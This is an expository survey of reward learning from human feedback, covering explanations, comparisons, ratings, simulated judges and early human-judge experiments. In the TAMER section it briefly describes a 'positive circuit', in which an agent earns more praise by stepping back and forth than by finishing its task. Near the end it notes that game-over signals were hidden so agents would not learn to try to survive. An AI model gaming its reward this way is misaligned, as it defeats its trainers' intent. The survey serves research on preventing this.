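A reason gives as much information as one well-chosen comparison when there are only two features, but can give as much as many comparisons when there are more. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) studies a learner that labels items one at a time and supports each label by pointing to an earlier example. If it labels a horse as a zebra and points to an earlier zebra, the teacher replies that the horse, unlike the zebra, has no stripes.

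In one example, each item has infinitely many yes-or-no features, and a single feature decides the label. The learner begins with an item that has none of the features, labelled "no", and one that has all of them, labelled "yes". It labels every new item "no", citing the featureless item each time. When it first makes a mistake, the teacher names the deciding feature, and the learner never errs again. Without the teacher's explanation, an opponent who picks the items could make the learner err on every one forever.

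The gap is infinite only if there are infinitely many features. With 1,000 features and no reasons, a learner that always goes with the majority of the remaining candidates makes at most nine mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of them. This roughly matches the information in a reason, since naming one of 1,000 features conveys up to log2(1,000), or about 10 bits. Explanations help less when they are noisy. Suppose ten features always occur together, only one of them matters, and it has a weight of 3. Under Basu and colleagues' formula with β = 1, one answer of "size" raises the probability that size is the feature that matters from 10% to 69%.

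*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compares reasons with other kinds of help. An agent has to find a hidden sequence of L steps, each with S options, and gets a reward only if every step is right. The table shows how the paper's measure of difficulty, roughly the number of attempts the agent may need, grows with S and L. The last column ignores constant factors.

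| What the person tells the agent | Growth | Five steps, ten options each |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole sequence is right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first mistake | S × L | 50 |
| What that step should have been | L | 5 |
| The whole correct sequence | constant | 1 |

The drop from 100,000 to 50 is so large partly because an attempt with four steps right gets the same bare "no" as one with none right. Suppose the person instead compared pairs of attempts, preferring the one with more correct steps and calling equal ones a tie. The agent could test two new options for one step in each comparison, so five comparisons would settle each step and 25 would settle the whole sequence. For tasks where people can recognise partial success, the theoretical advantage of explanations over comparisons is much smaller than the first two rows of the table suggest.

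Xu and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, learning from verbal feedback is never harder than learning from the reward itself if the feedback lets the agent tell different rewards apart.

### Treating every kind of feedback as a choice

A learner that receives comparisons, reasons and other kinds of feedback needs a common scale for them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating everything a person does as a noisy choice from a set of options. The designer has to specify what the options were, and what robot behaviour each one stands for. If R(c) is the average reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, then

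P(the person chooses c) = exp(β × R(c)) / Σ exp(β × R(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options c′. With two clips as the options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Other kinds of feedback need more interpretation:

| What the person does | Options they had | Behaviour the options stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two clips | The two clips | The clips themselves |
| Demonstrates the task | Every trajectory they could have shown | The trajectories themselves |
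| Switches the robot off | Switch it off or leave it alone | Standing still from then on, or carrying on |
| Rewards or punishes the robot | Reward or punish | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Every instruction they could have given | Any path that fits the instruction, all equally likely |

As an example with language, suppose a shelf holds all four combinations of size and colour, and the person can ask for "a large one" or "a red one". Asking for a large one is treated as an even chance of getting the large red box or the large blue box. If the weights are (3, 0), the average reward is 3 for "a large one" and 1.5 for "a red one", so the person asks for a large one 82% of the time. If the weights are (0, 3), they do so 18% of the time. Asking for a large one therefore shifts the odds by 4.5 to 1 towards (3, 0). This is less than the 20 to 1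 for a stated reason, because even someone who cared only about size would get a large box half the time by asking for a red one.

In the model, what people leave out is also evidence about what they want. Consider a third hypothesis, with weights of (1.5, 1.5), under which the person cares equally about both features. That person would have a good reason to ask for "a large red one" if they could. Making that request available increases the shift towards (3, 0) and away from (1.5, 1.5), but only from 1.6:1 to about 1.9:1. In a clearer example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot could obey "do not go into the water" by never moving, but someone who wanted that would have told it to stay put.

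The learner can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, provided the answers are independent of each other given the reward. It can also choose which kind to request by taking the information gain of each and subtracting a penalty for the human time it takes. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were best early on, when the learner had little information about the reward, and comparisons were best later for fine-tuning.

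The approach relies on the designer knowing what options the person had. In a comparison, the options are on the screen, but with a demonstration or a sentence the designer has to guess what they were. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they did not notice a cheaper, fuller bag in dull packaging. A learner that assumes the shopper saw both bags will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

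Freedman and colleagues tested mistakes of this kind with simulated demonstrations in small grid worlds. The median loss of reward was zero, so the mistakes often made no difference to what the robot did, but in the worst cases the learner inferred the opposite of the truth. Reasons can mislead a learner in the same way. If the person never noticed the colour of the boxes, or if the menu of reasons did not include it, then "because of the size" does not show that they weighed colour and rejected it.

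### Instructions and descriptions

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares *instructions*, which tell an agent what action to take, with *descriptions*, which give the value of a feature. An explanation such as "because of the size" is closer to a description.

In their model, a guide advises a tourist who is picking mushrooms. There are three colours and three textures, so nine kinds of mushroom, and each colour and texture adds to or subtracts from a mushroom's value. Each patch contains three kinds. The guide sees the first patch and gives one piece of advice, and the tourist may then visit other patches alone. If the tourist visits H patches in all, the value of the advice is

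(1/H) × reward in the first patch + (1 − 1/H) × expected reward in an unseen patch.

The instruction "Take the spotted green mushroom" guarantees the best choice in the first patch if that is the best mushroom there. In later patches it helps only if spotted green mushrooms grow there, as they do in one patch in three. Otherwise the tourist picks at random. The statement "Spotted mushrooms are worth +1" may help in any patch where some mushrooms are spotted and others are not.

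In simulations, instructions worked better than descriptions when the tourist visited only the first patch, and descriptions worked better when there were enough unseen patches. For long trips, the best advice could be about a colour that was missing from the first patch. Instructions did relatively better when the first patch contained five kinds of mushroom instead of three, because it is harder to single out the best of five by describing one feature.

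Sumers and colleagues then had 99 people play the guide. Each advised 28 tourists, who visited one, two or four patches. The participants mostly gave instructions to tourists who visited one patch and descriptions to the others, as the model predicted. Contrary to the model, they rarely exaggerated. A guide who cares only about the tourist's reward would sometimes say that spotted mushrooms are worth +2 when they are worth +1, to make the tourist choose them more decisively.

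The experiment supports the idea that people adapt their advice to how independently the agent will act. It is weaker evidence about how people give advice in their own words, because the participants chose their words from menus and the simulated tourists already knew what every word meant. For reward learning, the result suggests that explanations help mainly when the agent has to handle new situations on its own. If someone is watching and only the current choice matters, telling the agent which box to take is enough.

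### When the assumptions fail

All these results assume that people know their own reasons. If the learner allows for random errors, they only slow it down, but a consistent bias can mislead it completely. Suppose a person says "size" every time because it sounds more sensible than "colour". The answer is then equally likely under both hypotheses, so it should not shift the odds. But a learner that assumes β = 1 will multiply its odds in favour of size by 20 each time, reaching about 8,000 to 1 after three answers. Xu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that feedback is unbiased, meaning that the true hypothesis fits it best on average.

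Bar Oz and colleagues calculate how many extra mistakes faulty answers can cause. Suppose a learner would make at most d mistakes with a perfect teacher, and the teacher gives a wrong label or a wrong reason in at most k rounds. A simple strategy limits the learner to (k + 1) × d + k mistakes. With d = 10 and k = 5, the limit is 65 mistakes instead of 10. They also construct a problem in which no strategy can guarantee fewer than (k + 1) × d − k − 2 mistakes, or 53 in this example. When the teacher gives only labels, by contrast, the number of extra mistakes per wrong label approaches one as wrong labels accumulate. The constructed problem is deliberately hard. It uses a technique from cryptography so that d reasons together reveal the rule, but any smaller number reveals nothing. In some other problems, faulty reasons do much less damage.

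One partial remedy is to let people say "I don't know". In Basu and colleagues' simulations with one set of true weights, this option raised the probability that the learner assigned to nearly correct weights from 0.6 to 0.8. But the probability fell to 0.23 when the learner also tried to predict who would say "I don't know" and when, and chose its questions accordingly. Basu and colleagues suspect that volume removal, their method of choosing questions, works badly with this kind of prediction.

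The learner also has to connect the person's words to something it can measure. "Size" might mean height, volume or how much of the picture the box fills, and a robot that uses the last of these will prefer whichever box is closest to the camera. Basu and colleagues avoid the problem by using features that people can understand, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. They point out that features a neural network learns for itself may not have names that people understand. In the box example, if the learner has only seen large red boxes and small blue ones, it may have developed a single internal feature for "large and red", with no separate feature for "size" to refer to. It would then have to get the distinction from a designer, other data or a language model.

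Some methods also assume that features the person did not mention are irrelevant. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses this assumption to create extra training examples by swapping the unmentioned features between the two options. The assumption can be wrong even when the person answers honestly and correctly. Suppose someone gives a weight of 2 to size, 1.5 to redness and 1 to having a handle. They prefer a large red box with a handle to a small blue box without one, and name size as the main reason. A learner that ignores the other two features will predict that they prefer a large blue box without a handle to a small red box with a handle. But the small box scores 2.5 and the large one 2, so they would pick the small one 62% of the time.

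Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that some preferences do not break down into features. Someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size.

A more cautious learner could treat silence as weak evidence that a feature matters less, but even this can mislead it if the person was not trying to be informative. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Milli and Dragan give the example of a robot that watches someone walk along a pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. A person who is just walking might use the pavement half the time even if the grass is allowed, so seeing them there only doubles the odds that the grass is forbidden. A person who is teaching would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed, so a robot that assumes it is being taught will conclude that the grass is certainly forbidden.

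Milli and Dragan prove that if the robot has to guess, it is safer to assume that the person is not teaching. A robot that wrongly assumes this does at least as well as one that wrongly assumes the person is teaching. In data from 60 people who gave demonstrations, the robot that assumed they were not teaching did slightly better even with those who had been asked to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant.

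Sumers and colleagues' results are mixed on this point. A simulated tourist who considered why the guide had chosen a piece of advice earned an average of 0.94 per unseen patch, compared with 0.79 for one who took the advice literally. But the whole improvement came from instructions. With descriptions, which are closer to explanations, considering the guide's reasons reduced the average reward by 0.07. A learner that hears "because of the size" would therefore do better to raise its estimate for size and leave its estimate for colour unchanged until it can show the person a large blue box and a small red one.

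## Experiments with simulated judges

The results so far mostly concern rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Experiments are needed to find out whether neural networks can use the same judgements, and most of these experiments rely on simulated judges. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, cite a review of methods published between 2012 and 2024 for learning from comparisons. The review found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the methods on people other than themselves.

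A typical experiment starts with a task that already has a reward function, such as making a simulated robot walk. The researchers hide the function from the agent but use it to generate the judge's feedback. After training, they score the agent with the same function. They couldn't score an agent this way with a human judge, because nobody has access to a person's true reward function.

Simulation also saves a lot of human time. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) present a standard set of tasks and simulated judges. They tested one learning method on two robot-arm tasks with six judges and ten repetitions each, for a total of 120 training runs. Each run had a budget of at least 10,000 comparisons, so the total was at least 1.2 million. At about 900 answers an hour, the pace in Christiano and colleagues' backflip experiment, a person would have needed over 1,300 hours.

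### How a simulated judge answers

The simplest judge adds up the hidden reward over each clip and picks the clip with the higher total. It never errs, never tires and always answers. Earlier studies mostly used this perfect judge, which Lee and colleagues consider unrealistic, so they added five departures from it:

| Departure | What the judge does | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Picks each clip with its Bradley–Terry probability | β = 1 |
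| Short-sightedness | Gives each step 10% less weight than the next one | γ = 0.9 |
| Mistakes | Reverses one answer in ten, however obvious the answer | ε = 0.1 |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips are poor | Threshold that follows the agent's progress |
| Ties | Answers "equal" if the totals are close | Threshold that follows the agent's progress |

The first two rows come from one formula. Write r_t for the hidden reward at step t of a clip with H steps. The judge gives clip A the score

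S(A) = γ^(H−1) × r_1 + … + γ × r_(H−1) + r_H

and then uses β × S(A) as the clip's total reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. As before, β measures how reliable the judge is. With γ = 1, every step counts equally.

With a γ of 0.9, the judge bases its score mostly on the end of a clip. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight, and the first step counts less than a hundredth as much as the last. A robot that stumbled at the start of the clip and then recovered would score almost as well as one that never stumbled.

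The effect of β = 1 depends on the units of the reward. If two clips differ in reward by 1, the judge picks the worse one 27% of the time. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change what the agent should do, but the clips then differ by 10, and the judge picks the worse one about once in 22,000 queries. Judges with the same β may therefore have very different error rates on different tasks.

Lee and colleagues avoid this problem for skips and ties by setting the threshold at a tenth of what the agent currently earns in an average clip, so the threshold rises as the agent improves. If that average is 20, the judge skips a pair when both clips earn less than 2, and calls a tie when the totals differ by less than 2.

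### What imperfect answers do to a learner

Lee and colleagues made the simulated judges depart from perfect judging in one way at a time, in two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. They tested an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' system and a newer method called PEBBLE. A PEBBLE agent explores varied situations before anyone judges it, and PEBBLE rescores all the agent's stored experience whenever the reward model changes.

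PEBBLE did better than the other method in most tasks. Both methods learned fairly well when every answer was correct, even if the judge skipped some queries or called some ties. Both often did badly when the judge made mistakes or chose at random. Lee and colleagues draw no separate conclusion about short-sighted judges.

In the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, judges who could skip or call ties were more useful than the perfect judge. This may be because the perfect judge has to name a winner even when two clips are almost equally good. In the Bradley–Terry fit, that answer pushes the two rewards apart just as any other choice of winner would, while a tie pulls them together.

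Christiano and colleagues guarded against wrong answers by assuming that one in ten was random, which reduces the penalty for disagreeing with the judge. When Lee and colleagues added this assumption to PEBBLE and tested it with a judge who reversed one answer in ten, the gains were marginal.

In a test of ways to choose queries for the four-legged robot, PEBBLE did best when the queries used pairs whose winner the reward model was least certain about. These queries led to more ties than randomly chosen ones, but the agents still earned more reward. However, the judge in that test could call ties and never gave a wrong answer, so the test left out the mistakes people make on close pairs.

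### Six forms of judgement compared

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* goes beyond comparisons. It tests six forms of feedback in ten simulated tasks: six in which robots learn to move, one with a robot arm and three in which a car drives in traffic. A program produced all the feedback:

| Form | What one item contains |
|---|---|
| Rating | A grade from 1 to 10 for a clip, based on its total reward |
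| Comparison | The better of two clips |
| Demonstration | A clip of an expert agent |
| Correction | A clip of an expert that started from the same situation as the learner and did better |
| Description | The average reward for a group of similar situations and actions |
| Descriptive comparison | The better of two such groups |

Each data set held 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps, except those for the two descriptive forms, which held 10,000 groups. The team fitted a reward model to each data set and then trained agents on that model with no further feedback.

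With error-free feedback, the two descriptive forms generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did best in a task with a swimming robot. Other forms matched or beat comparisons in every task. In three tasks, some of the learned rewards produced agents as good as the experts. In others, including the swimming task, they produced agents that did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

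Agents did not reliably perform better when their learned reward tracked the true reward more closely. In a task with a four-legged robot, the learned rewards tracked the true reward closely, but the agents were mediocre. With a humanoid robot, rewards learned from demonstrations tracked it poorly, but the agents performed nearly as well as the experts. Measuring only the reward model's accuracy can therefore be misleading.

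The team then added random errors to the rewards the program used to compute its answers. These errors reversed comparisons mainly when the clips were close in value. For demonstrations, the team instead added errors to the recorded situations and actions. As the errors grew, rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those learned from descriptions or demonstrations.

Agents often performed surprisingly well with the less accurate rewards, and moderate errors sometimes helped, especially with corrections. The team suspects that the errors kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences between similar clips. This would fit the advantage Lee and colleagues found for ties.

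Noise seems to have done less damage here than in Lee and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that their walking tasks allowed only 500 to 2,000 comparisons. The kind of noise may also matter. According to the six-form study, errors concentrated on close pairs may understate human error, which includes slips and misunderstandings on easy pairs.

### Whether equal counts are a fair budget

Ten thousand descriptions help a learner far more than ten thousand comparisons. The learner has to spread the answer to one comparison over as many as 100 steps, while a description comes with a number for one kind of moment.

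The program made the descriptions by sorting every moment in the 10,000 clips, up to 500,000 moments, into 10,000 groups and averaging the true reward in each group. This adds to the imbalance because it produces a condensed table of the hidden reward function. A person who could fill in such a table for combinations of joint angles, speeds and motor commands would have little need to judge behaviour. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* acknowledges that descriptions would be difficult to collect in practice.

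Descriptive comparisons allow a fairer test, because they have the same possible answers as ordinary comparisons. They also did well, so part of the advantage probably comes from judging one kind of moment instead of a whole clip. But people find single moments of robot movement hard to judge.

The results would change again if the budget were measured in minutes. A person might demonstrate 50 steps in a few seconds with a good controller, but might find it impossible with a humanoid robot. Experiments with a simulated judge miss this difference because the judge produces every form of feedback almost instantly.

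### Learning from ratings

Kharyal and colleagues argue that ratings deserve more attention than they get, because a rating can have many possible answers and requires watching only one clip. Their method, R4, uses the grades only to put clips in order. At each training step, it does the following:

1. It draws one clip from each grade, for example one "bad", one "neutral" and one "good".
2. The reward model predicts each clip's total reward.
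3. The system ranks the clips by predicted reward, from 0 for the lowest.
4. It penalises the average squared difference between these ranks and the grades.

Suppose the grades are 0, 1 and 2, and the predicted rewards are 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5. The predicted ranks are then 1, 0 and 2. The model ranks the bad clip above the neutral one, so the penalty is (1² + 1² + 0²) / 3, or 0.67. In practice, R4 uses a smoothed version of the ranks, much as listwise search methods do.

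An earlier rating method from 2024 divides the range of predicted rewards into one band per grade and pulls every clip towards the middle of its band. This removes real differences between clips with the same grade. Kharyal and colleagues prove that R4 avoids this problem. If the ratings contain no errors and the ranking step is accurate enough, R4 accepts exactly the reward functions that put every higher-graded clip above every lower-graded one.

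R4 therefore loses one advantage of ratings. A grade of "bad" could mark a clip as unacceptable, but R4, like a comparison method, learns only which clips are better than others.

In three tasks with a fixed set of simulated ratings, agents trained with R4 learned faster or reached higher rewards than those trained with the earlier rating method. The team then collected simulated feedback during training in six other tasks, and compared R4 with the earlier rating method and three methods that learn from comparisons, including PEBBLE. R4 learned significantly faster than all four methods in three tasks and reached higher final rewards in four tasks. Otherwise, it roughly matched them.

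This budget counted one rating as equal to one comparison. A comparison requires watching two clips instead of one, so the ratings would have looked even better per clip watched. But the simulated judge made ratings unusually easy to use. It graded clips by fixed cut-offs on the true reward, so the learner didn't have to guess a private scale. It also used finer grades for poor clips early in training and merged them later.

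R4 also chose its clips differently from the other methods and asked more questions early in training. Removing both features made little difference in two of the three tasks tested, so they probably don't explain most of R4's advantage. Kharyal and colleagues also collected ratings from eight people, which were much less regular than the program's.

### Building ranked lists from comparisons

A learner can also get an ordering without asking for ratings or rankings. LiRE, which Choi, Jung and colleagues introduced in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), builds a ranked list by comparing two clips at a time. It compares each new clip with the one in the middle of the list, then with the one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until it finds the clip's place. If the judge calls a tie, the two clips share a place.

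Sorting 100 clips in this way takes at most 573 comparisons and orders all 4,950 pairs, while 573 separate comparisons would order only 573 pairs. The order of the extra pairs follows from the answers, so it adds nothing to the information in them, which is at most 573 bits. But the sorted list also shows how many clips lie between any two, which is a clue to how far apart they are in value.

A single wrong answer can put a clip in the wrong order with many others. If each new clip takes seven comparisons and the judge gets one in ten wrong, only 48% of clips reach their place without a wrong answer. A wrong answer at the last step moves a clip by one place, but one at the first step sends it to the wrong half of the list. An experiment with a perfect judge would not reveal this weakness.

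### Reasons generated by a program

Tien and colleagues' experiments show why a learner might need reasons as well as comparisons, even when the comparisons seem sufficient. Reward models that made very few errors on comparisons held back from training still misled the agents trained with them.

Hwang and colleagues built a version of their box example in a simulator, with a robot arm and two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in a task called Pick and always blue in a task called Place. The judge always preferred the clip in which the arm handled the larger cube, and gave the reason "the cube is larger". For the test, the team swapped the colours.

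Their method, ReCouPLe, makes the stated reason account for the choice:

1. A neural network turns each clip into a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow.
2. A language model that does not change during training turns the task description and the reason into arrows of the same kind.
3. The clip's reward measures how well its arrow matches that of the task. The system multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results.
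4. The system splits the clip's arrow into a part that lies along the reason's arrow and a remainder at right angles to it. The reward splits into two parts in the same way.
5. It fits the Bradley–Terry model to the judge's choices, using only the part of the reward that lies along the reason.
6. It adds a penalty if the remainders of the two clips have different rewards, and another if the reason's part takes over nearly all the reward.

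For example, suppose each arrow has two numbers and the reason lies along the first. The task's arrow is (1, 1), so a clip's reward is the sum of its numbers. The clip with the large red cube is (2, 1) and the one with the small blue cube is (0, −1). Their rewards are 3 and −1, so an ordinary reward model would give the judge's choice a probability of 98%. ReCouPLe uses only the first numbers, 2 and 0, which gives 88%. It also adds a penalty based on the squared difference between the second numbers, which is 4. Training therefore makes the first number account for the choice and brings the two clips' second numbers closer together.

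Nothing in these steps requires the first number to represent size. A network trained only on Pick could store redness there and still avoid every penalty. Training on both tasks makes this harder, because the same reason is paired with a red cube in one task and a blue cube in the other.

The table shows how often the reward model gave the preferred clip the higher reward after the swap. Guessing would score 0.50. Each figure is an average of three runs with 1,000 comparisons per task.

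| Training | Pick | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from one task | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Comparisons from both tasks | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Both tasks, with a simpler way of using reasons | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Both tasks, with ReCouPLe | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Both tasks, with ReCouPLe and reasons for a quarter of the pairs | 0.78 | 0.94 |

Before the swap, all the methods scored at least 0.94. Seeing both tasks explains only a little of the gain on Pick, from 0.54 to 0.60. Learning to predict which clip better fits the reason, as a separate exercise, hardly helped the simpler method. The learner had to be prevented from explaining the choice in any other way.

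The result for a quarter of the pairs matters because reasons take time to give. With reasons for half the pairs, the score on Pick was 0.77, slightly lower than with a quarter, so differences of a few points are probably due to chance. Reasons also reduced the number of comparisons needed on Pick. ReCouPLe scored 0.73 with 200 comparisons per task, while training without reasons scored 0.69 with 2,000. On Place, the scores with these same numbers of comparisons were about equal.

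ReCouPLe's advantage was less consistent when the team trained on four tasks. On Pick, the gap shrank, with ReCouPLe scoring 0.77 and comparisons alone scoring 0.71. On a cube-pulling task, comparisons alone did better, scoring 0.91 against 0.86. ReCouPLe's advantage was larger when the learner saw camera images instead of a list of each cube's size, colour and position. With images, the reward model trained on comparisons from Pick alone scored 0.17 after the swap, so it was mostly choosing by colour. The one trained with ReCouPLe on two tasks scored 0.71.

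The program, rather than a person, supplied the reason for each comparison. It attached the same true sentence to every pair, naming the one feature that mattered. Replacing that sentence with 16 different wordings raised the score on Pick to 0.87, so the method doesn't depend on exact phrasing. But the team chose the wordings, and all of them were correct and relevant.

A second set of experiments used more varied reasons. The program calculated how much each component of the hidden reward contributed to the preference, and was more likely to name the larger contributors. This is close to Basu and colleagues' model of how people name features, so it allows for random errors but not a consistent bias. After training on three tasks, ReCouPLe scored 0.66 on a new fourth task, while using comparisons alone scored 0.55.

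### Marked regions and marked moments

*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents EXPAND, a method in which the judge labels single actions as good or bad and explains the verdict by drawing boxes around the parts of the picture that matter. The system makes five copies of each picture and blurs everything outside the boxes to varying degrees. It then trains the agent to give the same verdict on the copies as on the original, and to assign each action the same value in both.

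The agent also received the game's own reward, so the experiments test whether explanations speed up ordinary reinforcement learning, not whether they can replace a reward function.

Guan and colleagues used a simulated judge in all five of their tasks, a simple taxi game and four Atari games. Previously trained agents supplied the verdicts, and hand-written programs drew the boxes. In the taxi game and Pong, EXPAND came close to the best possible play with 35% less experience and feedback. In the driving game Enduro, it reached a score of 60 after 80,000 steps, while a method without boxes needed 120,000 steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, the boxes gave no advantage over verdicts alone.

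People took part only in a further test on Enduro, in which three graduate students trained agents for at most 30 minutes per run. Software found and tracked the cars and lanes, so the students mainly had to remove boxes around irrelevant objects. They gave an average of 2,026 verdicts with boxes per run, compared with 2,405 plain verdicts in the same time. The agents trained with boxes did clearly better.

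This suggests that pointing can take little effort, but the count of 2,026 makes it look easier than it was. That count amounts to more than one explained verdict per second, but the system applied each response to all the pictures shown during a 1.8-second window, so the students probably made far fewer separate decisions. Software would also be less likely to propose useful boxes in a task without such distinct objects.

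In *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024), the judge compares two clips and then marks the steps, instead of regions, that were important for the choice. The learner estimates which steps matter to its own reward model by slightly altering the situation or action at each step and measuring how much the predicted reward changes. It adds a penalty if its estimate differs from the judge's marks. A further penalty favours explanations that rely on few steps.

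Karalus added this to PEBBLE and tested it on three simulated robots, with 700 comparisons and ten runs per condition. With a perfect judge, agents trained with marks learned faster on average in all three tasks, but the difference was conclusive only for Hopper, the one-legged robot. Agents trained with and without marks eventually reached the same reward. With Lee and colleagues' five departures from perfect judgment switched on, the marks significantly improved results in several cases and did no harm in the others.

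Again, the judge supplied different amounts of information under the same budget of 700 comparisons. Two 50-step clips need 100 yes-or-no marks, one per step, so 700 comparisons could come with 70,000 marks.

A bigger problem is that Karalus's program computed the marks from a previously trained agent, with a technique that also measures how an output responds to changes in the input. The judge and the learner therefore measured the importance of a step in similar ways. A person might mark the moment when the robot fell over, even if the reward depended more on a bad step half a second earlier.

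### Signals that people may not supply

A simulated judge can show whether a learner is able to use a signal, and failures are especially informative. Guan and colleagues also tried training the agent so that its own map of important regions matched the judge's boxes. This approach, borrowed from image recognition, failed to produce a usable agent in any of the five tasks, even though the boxes came from a program that correctly marked the important regions. Boxes drawn by people would be unlikely to make the approach work.

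A success is harder to interpret, because the judge often shares the learner's assumptions. Most simulated judges add up the reward over a clip, and most reward models assume that people do the same. But *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* cites evidence that people judge behaviour relative to what they expected. The team therefore tried a judge that measures how far a clip falls short of what an expert could have achieved:

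shortfall = expert's expected reward from the start of the clip − (reward earned in the clip + expert's expected reward from its end).

Suppose one clip begins with a car skidding, where an expert could expect a reward of 10. The agent earns 2 and ends where an expert could expect 8 more, so the shortfall is 0. Another clip begins on a clear road, where an expert could expect 50. The agent earns 5 and ends where an expert could expect 35 more, so the shortfall is 10. A judge that adds up rewards prefers the second clip, while a judge that measures shortfall prefers the first. In the tasks with moving robots, the two methods nearly always agreed, and the main experiments used sums. The methods can differ much more in tasks where rewards are rare.

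Karalus defends using a simulated judge by arguing that a study with a few participants could not have shown the gains with statistical confidence. Repeating a run ten times reduces the uncertainty from chance events in training. But all ten runs share the same assumptions about the judge, so repetition can't show whether people would mark the same steps. Researchers also chose the error rate of one in ten, and they need labels from real crowds to check it.

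## Experiments in which people compared, ranked or rated behaviour

### Praise and criticism for single actions

In some of the first experiments with human judges, people approved or disapproved of single actions. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), a person watches an agent play Tetris and rewards or punishes its moves. The agent learns to predict how much reward the trainer would give each possible move, then makes the move with the highest prediction. By their third game, agents cleared more than 50 lines on average, and they learned about ten times as fast as the best agents without a trainer. The result doesn't show how well the agents could eventually play.

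The trainers in Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) included people from outside computer science. An experimenter read them the instructions, and they practised for about ten minutes before training the agent for about 15.

A TAMER agent considers only the reward for its next move, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise its total reward over time. Praise can mislead the ordinary agent. Suppose someone teaching a robot to walk to a door five steps away gives +1 for each step towards the door and −0.5 for each step away from it. Walking straight to the door earns 5 and ends the task. Stepping forwards and back earns 0.5 per round trip, so more than ten round trips earn more than walking straight to the door. Researchers call such a loop a *positive circuit*. A TAMER agent avoids this one because the next step towards the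 door always has the higher predicted reward.

The drawback is that the trainer has to work out where each move will lead, because the agent doesn't. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) write that learners that look further ahead are easier on the trainer when they work, but harder to design. The researchers describe what they believed was the first successful learner of this kind, but add that TAMER still did better on many complex tasks.

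Praise also depends on what the trainer has come to expect. COACH, a method published by MacGlashan and colleagues in 2017, treats feedback as a measure of how much better an action is than the agent's current behaviour. An action with a value of 5 gets praise from a trainer who is used to seeing 3, but criticism from one who is used to seeing 6. These responses would contradict each other if both measured a single fixed reward function. COACH instead uses each response to make the action more or less likely, without fitting a reward model. Christiano and colleagues point out that the agent therefore learns only while someone is giving feedback, which is impractical for video games that take thousands of hours of practice.

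### From whole trajectories to short clips

In 2011, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag published one of the first systems that learned from comparisons, and they developed it further in 2012 and 2014. The person compared whole trajectories, and the system assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features the designers chose by hand. The tasks in the two later papers were small. Their robots had four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), while the robots used by Christiano and colleagues had dozens.

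Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as these earlier experiments, but used less than ten times as much human time. Comparing whole trajectories must therefore have taken more than ten times as long as comparing clips. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare clips, so the earlier judges would have needed at least half a minute per comparison.

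Those contractors judged six of the eight simulated robot tasks and all seven Atari games. They did not know the robots or the learning algorithm, and received a one- or two-sentence description of each task. Before judging a game, they also had to play it for five minutes. They gave 700 answers per robot task and 5,500 per game, which took between 30 minutes and five hours. Each answer about a game compared two clips of 25 time steps, so 5,500 answers covered 275,000 steps, about half a per cent of the 50 million on which each agent trained.

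To keep the agent from learning the goal in any other way, the team blacked out the score in every game and the speedometer in the driving game Enduro. They also removed signals that a robot had fallen over or that a game had ended, because an agent might learn from these that it should try to survive.

On the robot tasks, the 700 human answers ranged from half as efficient as a perfect simulated judge's answers to equally efficient. With 700 simulated answers, agents performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, and with 1,400 they did slightly better. The team suggests that the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success, which makes learning easier.

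The games were harder. People's answers were often about as useful as a set of simulated answers 40% smaller. With simulated answers, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider and Pong, but not in Space Invaders or Breakout. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people did worse than the simulated judge because they made mistakes, because different contractors working on the same run disagreed, and because contractors worked at uneven rates, so that too many answers concerned one stage of the agent's development.

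Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25 and that five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36. They concluded that reducing the number of answers much further would save little money.

Each result with human answers comes from a single run, while those with simulated answers are averages of three or five runs. One of the researchers judged the other two robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that the method works across a range of tasks, but weak evidence of how much better or worse people did on any one task.

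For the one-legged Hopper, contractors were told to prefer the robot whose centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by height. For the robot arm Reacher, they were told that being near the target half the time was worse than staying at an intermediate distance throughout. These instructions come close to describing a reward function in words. The experiments therefore showed that people can apply such a rule to video clips well enough to train an agent, which is slightly different from showing that they can convey their own goals.

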